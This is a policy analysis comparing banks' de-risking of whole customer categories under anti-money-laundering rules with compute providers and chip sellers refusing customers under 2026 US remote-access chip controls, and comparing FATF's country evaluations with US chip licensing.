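A high threshold would remove most of this disadvantage, because the expensive engineering is needed to check many small customers automatically. A small provider with five large customers could review them by hand for $25,000 a year, plus the cost of writing a compliance program and having somebody test it. A provider with no large customers would have almost nothing to do. The largest providers would still have the advantage of experienced staff and familiar forms, but the price of chips would be a much bigger obstacle for a small competitor.

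A rule requiring full checks on every account would favor the largest companies much more. Small providers could lower the price of each check by using a shared service instead of building their own, but every provider would still have to connect the service to its sign-up system, which is a large part of the cost the coalition described.

Supporters of compute checks can reply that providers already collect names, addresses and payment details for billing, and look for stolen cards and unusual behavior to prevent fraud. The coalition itself told Commerce that providers have extensive experience with such programs. A fair estimate should therefore count only the additional work. The 2024 proposal also did not require every provider to collect identity documents and live photographs, although the coalition's example of a new system assumes that they would. The coalition answers that the proposal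 gave no clear standard for a less strict check, so providers facing large penalties would choose the stricter one.

Existing checks would save providers the most money on large customers. Before signing a $50 million contract, a provider has probably already looked into the buyer's finances and legal status, so it mainly needs to add questions about owners and parent companies. For a $500 customer, the provider may know only that a card payment went through. It would have to build most of an identity check from scratch, for an account that brings in little money to cover the cost.

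## How whole groups of customers lose service

A bank can lose money by keeping an honest customer. Suppose a small money transmitter, a business that sends its customers' cash abroad, earns its bank $2,000 a year in fees and costs $1,500 a year to check. The bank also believes that each year one in a thousand such businesses will lead to a $1 million penalty, which adds an expected cost of $1,000 per account. The bank therefore expects to lose $500 a year on the account and closes it.

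The one-in-a-thousand figure is an average for all money transmitters. This one may be honest, but finding out would cost the bank more than the account is worth. If the bank makes the same calculation for every money transmitter, it will drop 999 innocent businesses for every guilty one it avoids. This is de-risking, which the Treasury defines as cutting off or restricting broad classes of customers indiscriminately instead of managing each one's specific risks, according to Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023).

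Suppose a bank loses $500 a year on a money transmitter's account. Raising its fees by $600 a year would turn that loss into a $100 profit, so some customers in risky categories keep their accounts but pay more. The bank's calculation leaves out everyone else's losses. Closing the account would save the bank $500 a year even if the transmitter then went out of business and its customers had to pay $30,000 a year more to send money home.

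### Who gets dropped

The most careful American evidence comes from the border with Mexico, where banks handle a lot of cash and cross-border payments. In 2016, bank branches there filed, on average, two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports as branches in other high-risk counties. GAO surveyed 406 banks nationwide, including all 115 that operated in the border region, about their decisions from 2014 to 2016. An estimated 80 percent of the border banks had closed accounts over money laundering risk. Cash-intensive small businesses were among the most common business customers to lose accounts this way, according to GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018).

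That 80 percent is a share of banks, so a bank that closed one account counts as much as one that closed a thousand. It also includes closures that GAO doesn't consider de-risking, because the bank had credible evidence of a crime. On a second question, which comes closer to measuring de-risking, an estimated 80 percent of border banks had also limited accounts, or refused to offer them, because a type of customer drew more attention from regulators. Both estimates have a margin of error of 11 points. The response rate was 46.5 percent, and banks with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

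Nearly every account of the problem mentions money transmitters. In a separate 2018 study of payments to fragile countries such as Somalia, GAO interviewed 12 of them. All 12 had lost bank accounts or had accounts restricted in the previous ten years, and nine had moved some money outside the banking system, for example with cash couriers. GAO did not choose the 12 at random, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. GAO warned that channels outside the banking system are generally less transparent than banks and more open to money laundering and terrorist financing, so closing an account can make a payment harder to trace.

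Banks also drop other banks as customers. A small bank in Belize can't easily make dollar payments itself, so it keeps an account with a larger correspondent bank that can. Rice, von Peter and Boar, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2020, found from payment-message data that the number of correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The decline was steeper in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

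For charities that work in conflict zones, delayed transfers are more common than closed accounts. The Charity & Security Network, which represents such groups, commissioned a survey of about 300 American nonprofits that work abroad, published in 2017. Two-thirds had some difficulty with their banks. About 37 percent reported delayed transfers, but only about 6 percent had lost an account. Counting only closed accounts therefore misses most of the harm, such as when a charity's transfer for winter blankets doesn't arrive until April.

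### Low profit or fear of regulators

The Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023, because the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required one. Rosenberg (2023) presented it to finance officials from five allied countries in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*. In its fact sheet, the Treasury names profitability as the primary factor in banks' decisions to de-risk. If that is right, banks drop money transmitters because their accounts aren't profitable enough, and lighter regulation might not bring the accounts back.

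The two explanations overlap, though. Without the checks and the risk of a penalty, the bank in the example would make $2,000 a year from the transmitter, so the account is unprofitable only because of the rules. The Treasury partly accepted this, since it also found that the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance is a key factor, according to ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023). Low profit is a separate explanation only for a customer the bank would drop even without the rules, such as one that earns it $50 a year and takes up hours of a teller's time.

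Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* says that the strategy "breaks no new ground" and downplays the government's role. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* makes a similar criticism. Bankers on the border told GAO that recent enforcement had made them more conservative about which businesses they would serve. Radical Compliance's *Report Flags ‘Derisking Risk’ in Banking Sector* (2018) quotes some who described certain customers as "very high risk for the bank with very little reward". Bankers have a reason to blame regulators, since they would rather not admit that a customer wasn't worth the trouble, and the Treasury has a reason to blame the market instead of its own rules.

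GAO also built a statistical model of why counties lose bank branches. Counties with higher money laundering risk were more likely to lose them, but so were counties that were urban, younger or richer. This suggests that ordinary business reasons matter too. The correspondent banking figures are similarly ambiguous, because countries with weak controls often bring banks little business.

The rules probably cause much of the de-risking of small customers by eliminating the thin margins on their accounts. They matter less for customers who were never profitable. To separate the effect of the rules from that of low profitability, a researcher could compare accounts with the same yearly revenue but different risk labels, before and after a large penalty against another bank. Banks hold that data, and GAO recommended in 2018 that regulators examine how their oversight affects banks' willingness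 to provide service.

### From Operation Choke Point to the fair banking order

Officials can also push banks to drop customers, or customers may suspect that officials have done so. In 2013 the Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point and sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors it suspected of handling money for fraudulent merchants. The FDIC had earlier published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk. The list included payday lenders, pornographers and sellers of ammunition, all legal businesses.

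Payday lenders and Republicans in Congress said the government was using Operation Choke Point to make banks shut down industries it disliked. The Department of Justice replied that it was pursuing fraud. In 2015, the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played an inconsequential role in the operation, though some of its officials had been openly hostile to payday lending. By then the FDIC had withdrawn its list of merchant types associated with high-risk activity, and it told examiners to put any recommendation to close an account in writing. The Department of Justice ended the operation in 2017.

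In January 2021, the OCC made the most direct attempt to forbid de-risking by issuing a rule that required the largest banks to judge each customer individually, by measurable and impartial standards. The OCC paused the rule two weeks later, after the change of administration, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

President Trump returned to the subject in August 2025 with an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It gave regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad, from the guidance their examiners use. It also told them to find and act against banks that had closed accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful business. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed barring examiners from criticizing a bank over reputation risk. In December the OCC published early findings on the nine largest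 banks. It said they had restricted service to industries such as oil, firearms and digital assets between 2020 and 2023.

Removing reputation risk helps customers whom examiners or bankers dislike, such as a gun shop with unremarkable, well-documented accounts. It does little for the money transmitter, because the bank still has to spend $1,500 on checks and still risks the $1 million penalty. A penalty for wrongful refusal could do more. If the bank faced a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $5 million penalty for dropping the transmitter unfairly, its expected loss from closing the account would be $500, the same as its loss from keeping the account open. But the bank could then be penalized for either serving or refusing the same customer, and would probably respond with more paperwork.

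The policy has also been inconsistent. Nine months after the fair banking order, the same president signed an order that led regulators to encourage banks to ask more about some customers' immigration status.

### Remedies for bank customers

Regulators have usually responded with guidance, telling banks repeatedly that they needn't treat every money transmitter or charity as high-risk. Guidance can correct a real misunderstanding, but it doesn't bind prosecutors, and a cautious bank may give more weight to the last large fine than to a regulator's reassurance. In 2023 the Treasury recommended clearer rules for money transmitters, as well as programs "supervised on a risk basis", possibly with attention to financial inclusion (Nicodemus 2023). At present, examiners have much more reason to criticize a bank for keeping one account it should have closed than for closing 300 without looking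 at any of them. An examiner who had to consider inclusion might criticize those closures too.

A safe harbor is a promise that a bank will not be punished if it follows certain steps. In the example, a safe harbor that cut the expected penalty from $1,000 to $400 would let the bank earn $100 a year from the account. The US has a very narrow safe harbor, for banks that keep an account open at the written request of investigators. A broad one would be riskier, since launderers would study the required steps and pass them. A broad safe harbor would work best if the steps included real investigation, but then checking would cost more and the account might become unprofitable again.

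The European Union gives every legal resident a right to a basic payment account, though a bank can still refuse if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering law. The right covers only consumers, so it doesn't help charities or money transmitters. France goes further and lets a company that a bank has turned away ask the central bank to name one that must open a basic account for it. This helps a bakery that needs to pay its suppliers, but it is less useful to a money transmitter, whose business depends on services that a basic account doesn't include.

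Giving customers notice and a way to appeal costs the bank less. For contracts made since late April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account and a reason specific enough for the customer to understand, with exceptions for suspected crime. The customer can complain to an independent ombudsman. The US Treasury suggested in its strategy looking for ways to give charities and money transmitters longer notice. Confidentiality limits what a bank can tell a customer, because a full explanation could reveal a suspicious activity report. But there is usually no such report on a customer dropped as part of a whole category, so the bank could tell them that it no longer serves businesses of their kind.

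Of these measures, only a safe harbor or a subsidy makes an unprofitable customer profitable. Notice and appeal at least give customers time to find another bank and a way to correct mistakes, and they seem the easiest of the four to apply to computing power.

### Chip sellers go further than the rule

Chip sellers began to exclude customers by category before the US restricted remote access in November 2026. That summer, Nvidia told cloud companies around the world that at least 51 percent of their business must come from outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Sales staff communicated the requirement verbally, apparently with no official document, and it applied only to new contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes the 51 percent as a share of revenue,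 while Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of services. An operator that rents 60 percent of its chips to Chinese customers at a discount might therefore meet the requirement if it is measured by revenue but not if it is measured by services. Nvidia had also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half during the year.

After the rule took effect, the condition became much stricter. Sellers told "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, that they would supply no chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese companies. This account comes from a CNBC report based on two unnamed people, as summarized in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

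The rule's remote-access control lets a data center give Chinese companies access to up to 12 million TPP, or about 757 H100s, without a license. Suppose a neocloud in Poland with 50,000 H100s rents 100 of them to a Chinese game studio. That is 0.2 percent of its chips and far below the threshold, but under the sellers' reported condition, the neocloud would have to drop the studio or go without new chips. If the report is accurate, this is de-risking as the Treasury uses the term, because the sellers exclude a whole class of customers without looking at what any of them does.

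The neocloud would probably comply, because keeping the customer could be a losing bet. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer that rents 50 H100s all year pays $876,000. At a 20 percent margin, the neocloud makes $175,200, or $170,200 after a thorough $5,000 review. But if the customer brings a 1 percent chance of losing the chip supply, and that would cost the neocloud $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000. The neocloud is then $29,800 better off without the customer. Banks can lose money on a small account because of the cost of checking it, but for a neocloud the risk of losing one supplier can outweigh the profit from a customer that pays almost a million dollars a year.

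Nvidia also told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story that cites three people. This is a less clear example of excluding whole countries than the first case, because most buyers there now need a license and a seller that shipped without one would break the law. The halt goes beyond the rule only if it also covers companies with American parents, which are exempt, or if it continues after buyers get licenses. The sources did not know whether it was temporary. An executive at a cloud provider complained of "no guidance on execution" and said nobody knew how to apply.

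Lenders have added to the pressure. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The rule targets customers like ByteDance, so this effect is intended. But a bank with no staff who understand chip rules may find it simplest to avoid every borrower with Chinese tenants. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, The Straits Times reports that a property consultant used that phrase to describe the market in Johor, Malaysia's main data center region, and described investors as more selective.

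Other refusals have targeted named companies. DayOne, a Singapore data center owner, is ending its contracts with a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over alleged chip smuggling to China. DayOne told lenders this just after the US put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, which bars them from buying such chips without a license, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*. Malaysia advised its data centers not to serve the seven listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. A company can be listed by mistake, but the listing doesn't apply to similar companies, and the listed company at least knows who listed it.

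### Who may lose access next

These reports concern Chinese companies and the neoclouds that serve them. None describes a provider turning away a foreign university, a small laboratory or a company with Chinese staff, but the rule was only weeks old when the reports appeared. The incentives will probably lead to some such refusals.

Resellers of computing power most closely resemble money transmitters. Both pass a service on to customers whom their own supplier can't see, so both can lose their account because of one bad customer. The condition that sellers set for neoclouds already works in a similar way. Small resellers will probably suffer most, because a large one can afford to trace its customers' owners and show the results to its supplier.

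Companies with Chinese owners or founders may have trouble getting service even when the rule doesn't cover them. Suppose a French start-up is headquartered in Lyon, has a Chinese venture fund as a 4 percent shareholder, and employs an engineer who spends a month each year with her parents in Shanghai. It isn't a restricted company, but a provider would see Chinese investment and logins from China, and data centers are expected under the rule to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A cautious provider could turn the start-up away rather than have a lawyer review it.

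Evasion will make this worse. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites industry insiders who say Chinese AI companies are exploring ways to rent chips in the US and Europe through local companies without obvious ties to China. If some succeed and BIS catches them, providers will grow more suspicious of every young company with a Chinese founder and a large order. Honest companies would suffer for the others' deception, as honest money transmitters do.

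Shared projects can make universities abroad difficult customers, even though they usually have a public identity and no hidden owner. If a professor in Jakarta trains a model with a partner at a Chinese company, the provider has no simple way to tell that project from the rest of the university's work. The provider might then ask for a promise that no Chinese partner will use the account, and the professor might drop the partner to keep the account.

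If computing providers refuse small laboratories, the more likely reason is that a thorough review could cost the provider more than it earns from them. A rule that required such reviews only for large customers would avoid most of these refusals.

Some customers may gain from the change, at least for a while. Thousands of Nvidia B300 chips have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally intended for data centers serving Chinese companies. Stan reports that B300 rental prices fell about 7 percent in a month and that Asian data centers are seeking American buyers. A provider that has just lost its largest customers has good reason to reconsider a start-up in Lyon. But the Singapore provider quoted by TechRadar found it hard to attract enough international customers outside America.

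### Fewer places to go

A customer dropped by one American bank can try thousands of others, but someone who needs 10,000 connected chips may have only a few providers to ask.

If each provider independently refused a certain kind of customer half the time, a customer who asked ten providers would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being refused by all of them. With only three providers, the chance would be 12.5 percent. A shared reason for refusing increases exclusion much more than having few providers does. If all ten providers depend on the same chip supplier and the supplier forbids that kind of customer, the chance is close to 100 percent however many providers there are.

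The main difference from banking is that one private company, Nvidia, has something like the power to cut off every provider's supply of AI chips. A bank regulator can frighten all banks at once, but no private company can cut off every bank's supply of money. An unwritten condition from Nvidia's sales staff can therefore work like a regulation, but without a comment period or court review. A shared list of suspicious customers could have a similar effect. It would help providers catch a customer who split an order among them, but if one provider listed an honest customer by mistake, all the others would suspect that customer too.

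Customers who are refused computing power have some alternatives that bank customers lack, since nobody can build a private substitute for the dollar payment system. A university can apply for time on a public supercomputer, and a company with enough money can buy its own chips where the rules allow. Many smaller projects can run on older or weaker chips, though the work takes longer. Exclusion would therefore most hurt customers such as a start-up that needs more chips than it can borrow and can't afford to buy them.

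### Making a refusal easier to challenge

A compute rule could give refused customers some protection from the beginning. The simplest protection would be to require providers to give a written reason specific enough for the customer to answer. For example, a start-up in Lyon that is told the problem is a Chinese investor's 4 percent stake can send its shareholder register or buy the investor out, but it wouldn't know what to address if it were told only that it "does not meet our risk criteria".

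Telling customers that they are losing service is less risky for a cloud provider than for a bank. A launderer who is warned can empty the account before the bank closes it. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to chips immediately and still allow thirty days to download data, which lets an honest company keep its work without giving an evader more computing power. The provider would need an exception for stolen data or files that investigators want to preserve.

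An appeal would have to be fast, because a start-up with ten engineers might spend $200,000 a month on salaries, or $600,000 during a three-month appeal, before it trained anything. A small independent panel could decide within two weeks on the ownership papers alone, and it could see confidential information that the provider may not share with the customer. Because a provider can lawfully choose its customers, the panel could overturn a refusal only if a statute or the contracts gave it that power.

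BIS could issue guidance to reduce the fear behind many refusals. It could confirm that a data center may serve Chinese companies below the threshold without endangering its supply, and publish a list of checks that normally rebut the presumption against data centers that won't disclose their customers. Such a safe harbor is more practical for compute than for banks, because there are few large customers and a provider can investigate each one properly. It would not require Nvidia to sell to anyone. If sellers kept their stricter condition even with clear guidance, fear of the rule would no longer fully explain their decision, and Congress would have to decide whether a dominant supplier should be free to impose that condition.

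The regulator should also count refusals. Providers could report each year how many applicants they turned away, broken down by the applicant's country and size and the reason for refusal, without naming anyone. A sudden rise in refusals of Indonesian universities, for example, would show up within a year. American bank regulators never routinely collected such figures, so the best evidence on customers losing service near the Mexican border comes from a single survey that fewer than half the banks answered.

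## How countries keep their rules alike

A customer who fails one country's checks can try a bank in another country. If French banks questioned a launderer's cash and banks in a neighboring country didn't, he could drive it across the border, deposit it there, and send it back to France as an ordinary bank transfer.

Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their scheme for compute providers would depend on many countries adopting it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with looser oversight. Chinese customers have already moved work in this way by renting chips in Southeast Asia that they could not legally buy. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

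Governments have worked to align their anti-money-laundering rules for banks since 1989, when the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

### Two sets of grades

FATF publishes forty recommendations on matters such as customer identification, company ownership and suspicious activity reports. It can't make law, so each government writes the recommendations into its own. Its network now has more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to FATF (2026), though only about forty are full members. Most of the others take part through regional bodies.

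Officials from other countries evaluate each country and grade it in two ways. For technical compliance, they check whether its laws and institutions meet the requirements of each recommendation. For effectiveness, they judge eleven results, such as whether investigators use financial intelligence and whether courts confiscate criminal money. If a country requires banks to report suspicions, but banks file few reports and the police ignore them, it could get a good grade for the law and a poor one for results.

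FATF's new round of evaluations, which puts more weight on results, began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. The first reports covered Belgium and Malaysia (FATF, 2025). The American report is due in December 2026, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. In 2016, evaluators gave the US the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. FATF raised the grade in 2024, after Congress ordered an ownership registry. FinCEN has since exempted American companies from that registry, so the new report will show whether a powerful country gets a lower grade for undoing a reform.

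### Côte d'Ivoire's two years on the list

A country with bad enough grades usually has about a year to improve before FATF decides whether to put it on a public list. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. The "blacklist" has three countries. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for stricter checks on business with Myanmar (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). The grey list had 22 names in February 2026, including Haiti and South Sudan but also Kuwait and Monaco (Business Standard, *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list*, 2026).

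Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process. GIABA, the regional body for West Africa, published its evaluation of the country in 2023. On October 25, 2024, FATF put the country on the grey list, and the government agreed to an action plan. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government then strengthened bank supervision, improved access to information on company owners, and increased investigations and prosecutions for money laundering.

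On June 19, 2026, FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed the plan. Inspectors still had to visit and check that the reforms were working and would last before FATF could remove the country. FATF removed it on October 30, along with Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

FATF also threatens further action against countries that are slow to improve. At the same meeting, it said it would consider "next steps" against Vietnam, which is on the grey list, unless Vietnam makes tangible improvements by February 2027.

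### What a listing costs

Grey-listing puts pressure on a country because foreign banks and investors may decide that doing business there is too much trouble and withdraw, which is de-risking applied to a whole country. The listing itself doesn't restrict any transaction, and FATF doesn't ask banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with a listed country.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) give the largest estimate of the damage in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, and that only a little of the missing money seemed to have moved into unrecorded channels. They used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Capital flows depend on dozens of things, including American interest rates and a country's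 credit rating, so they used a statistical technique called lasso to choose which ones to control for.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, found a much smaller effect of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, which Kida and Paetzold also measured flows against. For an economy that produces $20 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate means a quarterly loss of about $1.5 billion, and the newer one means $260 million to $520 million.

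The two estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Banks and investors can anticipate a listing, and Kida and Paetzold noticed money leaving countries a few quarters before the announcement. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate what the formal listing adds after such early reactions. Their figure therefore better measures the effect of the announcement, but it probably understates the effect of the whole process. Kida and Paetzold's older figure may be too high, because FATF lists countries for weaknesses that could scare investors away even without a list.

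Earlier results were also mixed. Kida and Paetzold cite one study of 38 tax havens that found listing had little effect, and another, based on payment messages, that found a 7 to 10 percent drop in payments sent to listed countries but no consistent change in payments from them. The evidence as a whole suggests that listing reduces inflows, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

According to Lagarda and Verastegui, removal from the list reverses only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, probably because foreign banks rebuild relationships more slowly than they end them. A government therefore gains more from avoiding the list than from getting off it. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results show pressure on countries, not a reduction in money laundering.

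### Laws for the evaluators

A parliament can pass a money laundering law in a few weeks, but training investigators and judges takes years. Critics say that listed countries pass the laws and neglect the training. According to Lagarda and Verastegui's summary, Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argued in 2025 that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while doing real economic harm.

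FATF's own grades partly support the critics. Its president said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84 percent of the assessed outcomes in the world's least developed countries as low in effectiveness. That shows a large gap between the standards and the results, but not its cause. A government that adopts rules only to impress evaluators would get the same grade as one that can't afford forensic accountants.

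FATF has responded by giving results more weight and planning tailored assessments for countries with few resources, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Governments can game results too, for example by prosecuting many minor cases before an inspection. But this takes more work than passing a law and not using it, and inspectors can ask to see the case files.

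The European Union has gone further, because even its common laws left room for uneven enforcement. Its directives set goals, and each member state wrote and enforced its own laws to meet them. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the small Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, while Danish and Estonian supervisors shared responsibility for overseeing it. Bulgaria was on the grey list until October 2026, nearly twenty years after it joined the EU.

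Under laws adopted in 2024, a single rulebook will apply directly in every EU member state from July 10, 2027. A central Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in July 2025. From 2028 it is to supervise about forty of the riskiest cross-border financial companies itself and coordinate the national supervisors of the rest.

### One state and its chips

No international body sets standards for compute providers or grades countries on them. The US instead relies on its control over the supply of advanced chips.

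When BIS reviews an application to ship chips to one of the five countries where such shipments have needed licenses since November 2026, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. This is a kind of country evaluation, but one government writes the standard, judges whether countries meet it and imposes the penalty. The law firms that have analyzed the rule describe no action plan that would get a country off the list.

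Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia now face the same license requirement, even though some have better export control laws than others. Singapore and Malaysia have such laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its own, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws, as a researcher explains in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

Malaysia had also tried to address American concerns in advance. From July 14, 2025, it required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) mentions a Chinese company whose engineers reportedly took 80 terabytes of data to Malaysia and trained AI models in data centers there. The permit requirement would not have stopped them, because the chips they used stayed in Malaysia.

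Brazil, the fifth country, may be included partly because of a problem that also affects banks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Brazil has less stringent rules on disclosing who operates businesses, though he added that he does not follow Brazil closely. If he is right, better compliance with FATF's standard on company ownership would help chip sellers as well as banks.

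Chip licensing works faster than a FATF listing and doesn't need other countries' agreement. BIS can refuse a shipment within a week, while Côte d'Ivoire's listing came more than a year after its evaluation. A refusal affects one identifiable buyer, whereas a listing makes payments harder for exporters and families who have done nothing wrong.

FATF has an advantage because a country can't easily do without foreign banks. A launderer who hides money in a badly supervised country usually wants to spend it somewhere else, so the money has to pass through a bank that follows the standards. But a company that trains a model in a badly supervised country can copy the finished model anywhere over the internet. A single country with loose rules and enough chips could therefore do more damage to a compute standard than to a banking one.

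### Proposals for a common standard

Trager and colleagues made the proposal closest to FATF in 2023. They proposed an international organization that would certify countries, not companies, for their oversight of AI. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries specialized hardware. This would combine leverage like FATF's with control of chips.

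The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offered countries a similar bargain, but the US alone set the terms. It put 18 allies in a group that could receive unlimited chips, and China and other embargoed countries in a group that could expect to be refused. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to the US could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted.

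Heim and colleagues were more concerned with making oversight acceptable abroad. Foreign governments, which are also customers, may not want American cloud companies collecting information for the US government. Heim and colleagues suggested that industry standards designed to protect privacy could build trust, but said more research was needed on how to persuade countries to join.

For now, the US is making separate arrangements with individual countries. Singapore and the US agreed in November 2026 to work on practical terms for "trusted access" to advanced American technology. If other countries make similar deals, they could each end up making different commitments to the US. A data center in Johor, Malaysia, still couldn't rely on a customer check done in Singapore unless Malaysia and Singapore accepted each other's standards.

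### What rule-takers object to

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it will help American officials carry out checks and will act against companies that use Singapore to evade the controls. He also said that although Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, only 1 percent of the chips were used there and most went straight to other countries, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. His figures indicate that most of the chips are not in Singapore's data centers, but they do not show where the chips went.

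Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay neutral and accept data center investment from both the US and China. A rule that makes them choose customers by nationality ends that neutrality in one industry. They also object on commercial grounds that companies with American parents are exempt from the new country licenses, while a local telephone company or research institute that wants its own chips is not. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that firms could still rent from American cloud providers, and that the harm is to "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits".

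The same rule can also affect friendly countries. Companies that design advanced chips can qualify as "authorized" only if they are based in certain countries. Israel is not one of them, as Holland & Knight points out, so Israeli designers without separate approval face immediate disruption.

China objects to the whole policy. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

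With FATF too, a small group of mostly rich countries wrote standards that everyone else must meet. But nearly every government at least claims to oppose drug money and terrorism. No comparable agreement exists on keeping computing power from Chinese companies, and China would not join a body with that aim. A standard for reporting very large training runs or tracing hackers would have a better chance, because it would not have to target any member.

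### When other chips catch up

American leverage over data centers depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose American and Chinese chips both rent for $2 an hour, but the Chinese chip does 60 percent as much work in that time. A job that takes one hour on the American chip would then cost $3.33 on the Chinese one ($2 ÷ 0.6), so losing access to American chips would cost the customer $1.33. If the Chinese chip improved to do 90 percent as much work, the job would cost $2.22, and the loss would shrink to 22 cents.

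This leaves out software and supply. Customers would have to adapt their software, and a good chip is not an alternative if the factory can't make enough of them. Both constraints would preserve American leverage for a while after the chips became competitive.

BIS would still have some legal claims. It warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips could break its rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. But BIS couldn't threaten to withhold future shipments from a data center that bought only from Huawei. The US would have to rely more on its threat of import restrictions, which depends on access to the American market rather than American hardware.

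A shared standard would last longer than rules that depend on American chips, because it could require providers to check their customers regardless of who made the chips. It would still need the countries that make or buy alternative chips to take part, and they would have less reason to do so once they could manage without American ones. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could have gained access to another 50,000 H100s by making security commitments. That offer is worth much more when an alternative chip can do 60 percent of an H100's work than when it can do 90 percent.
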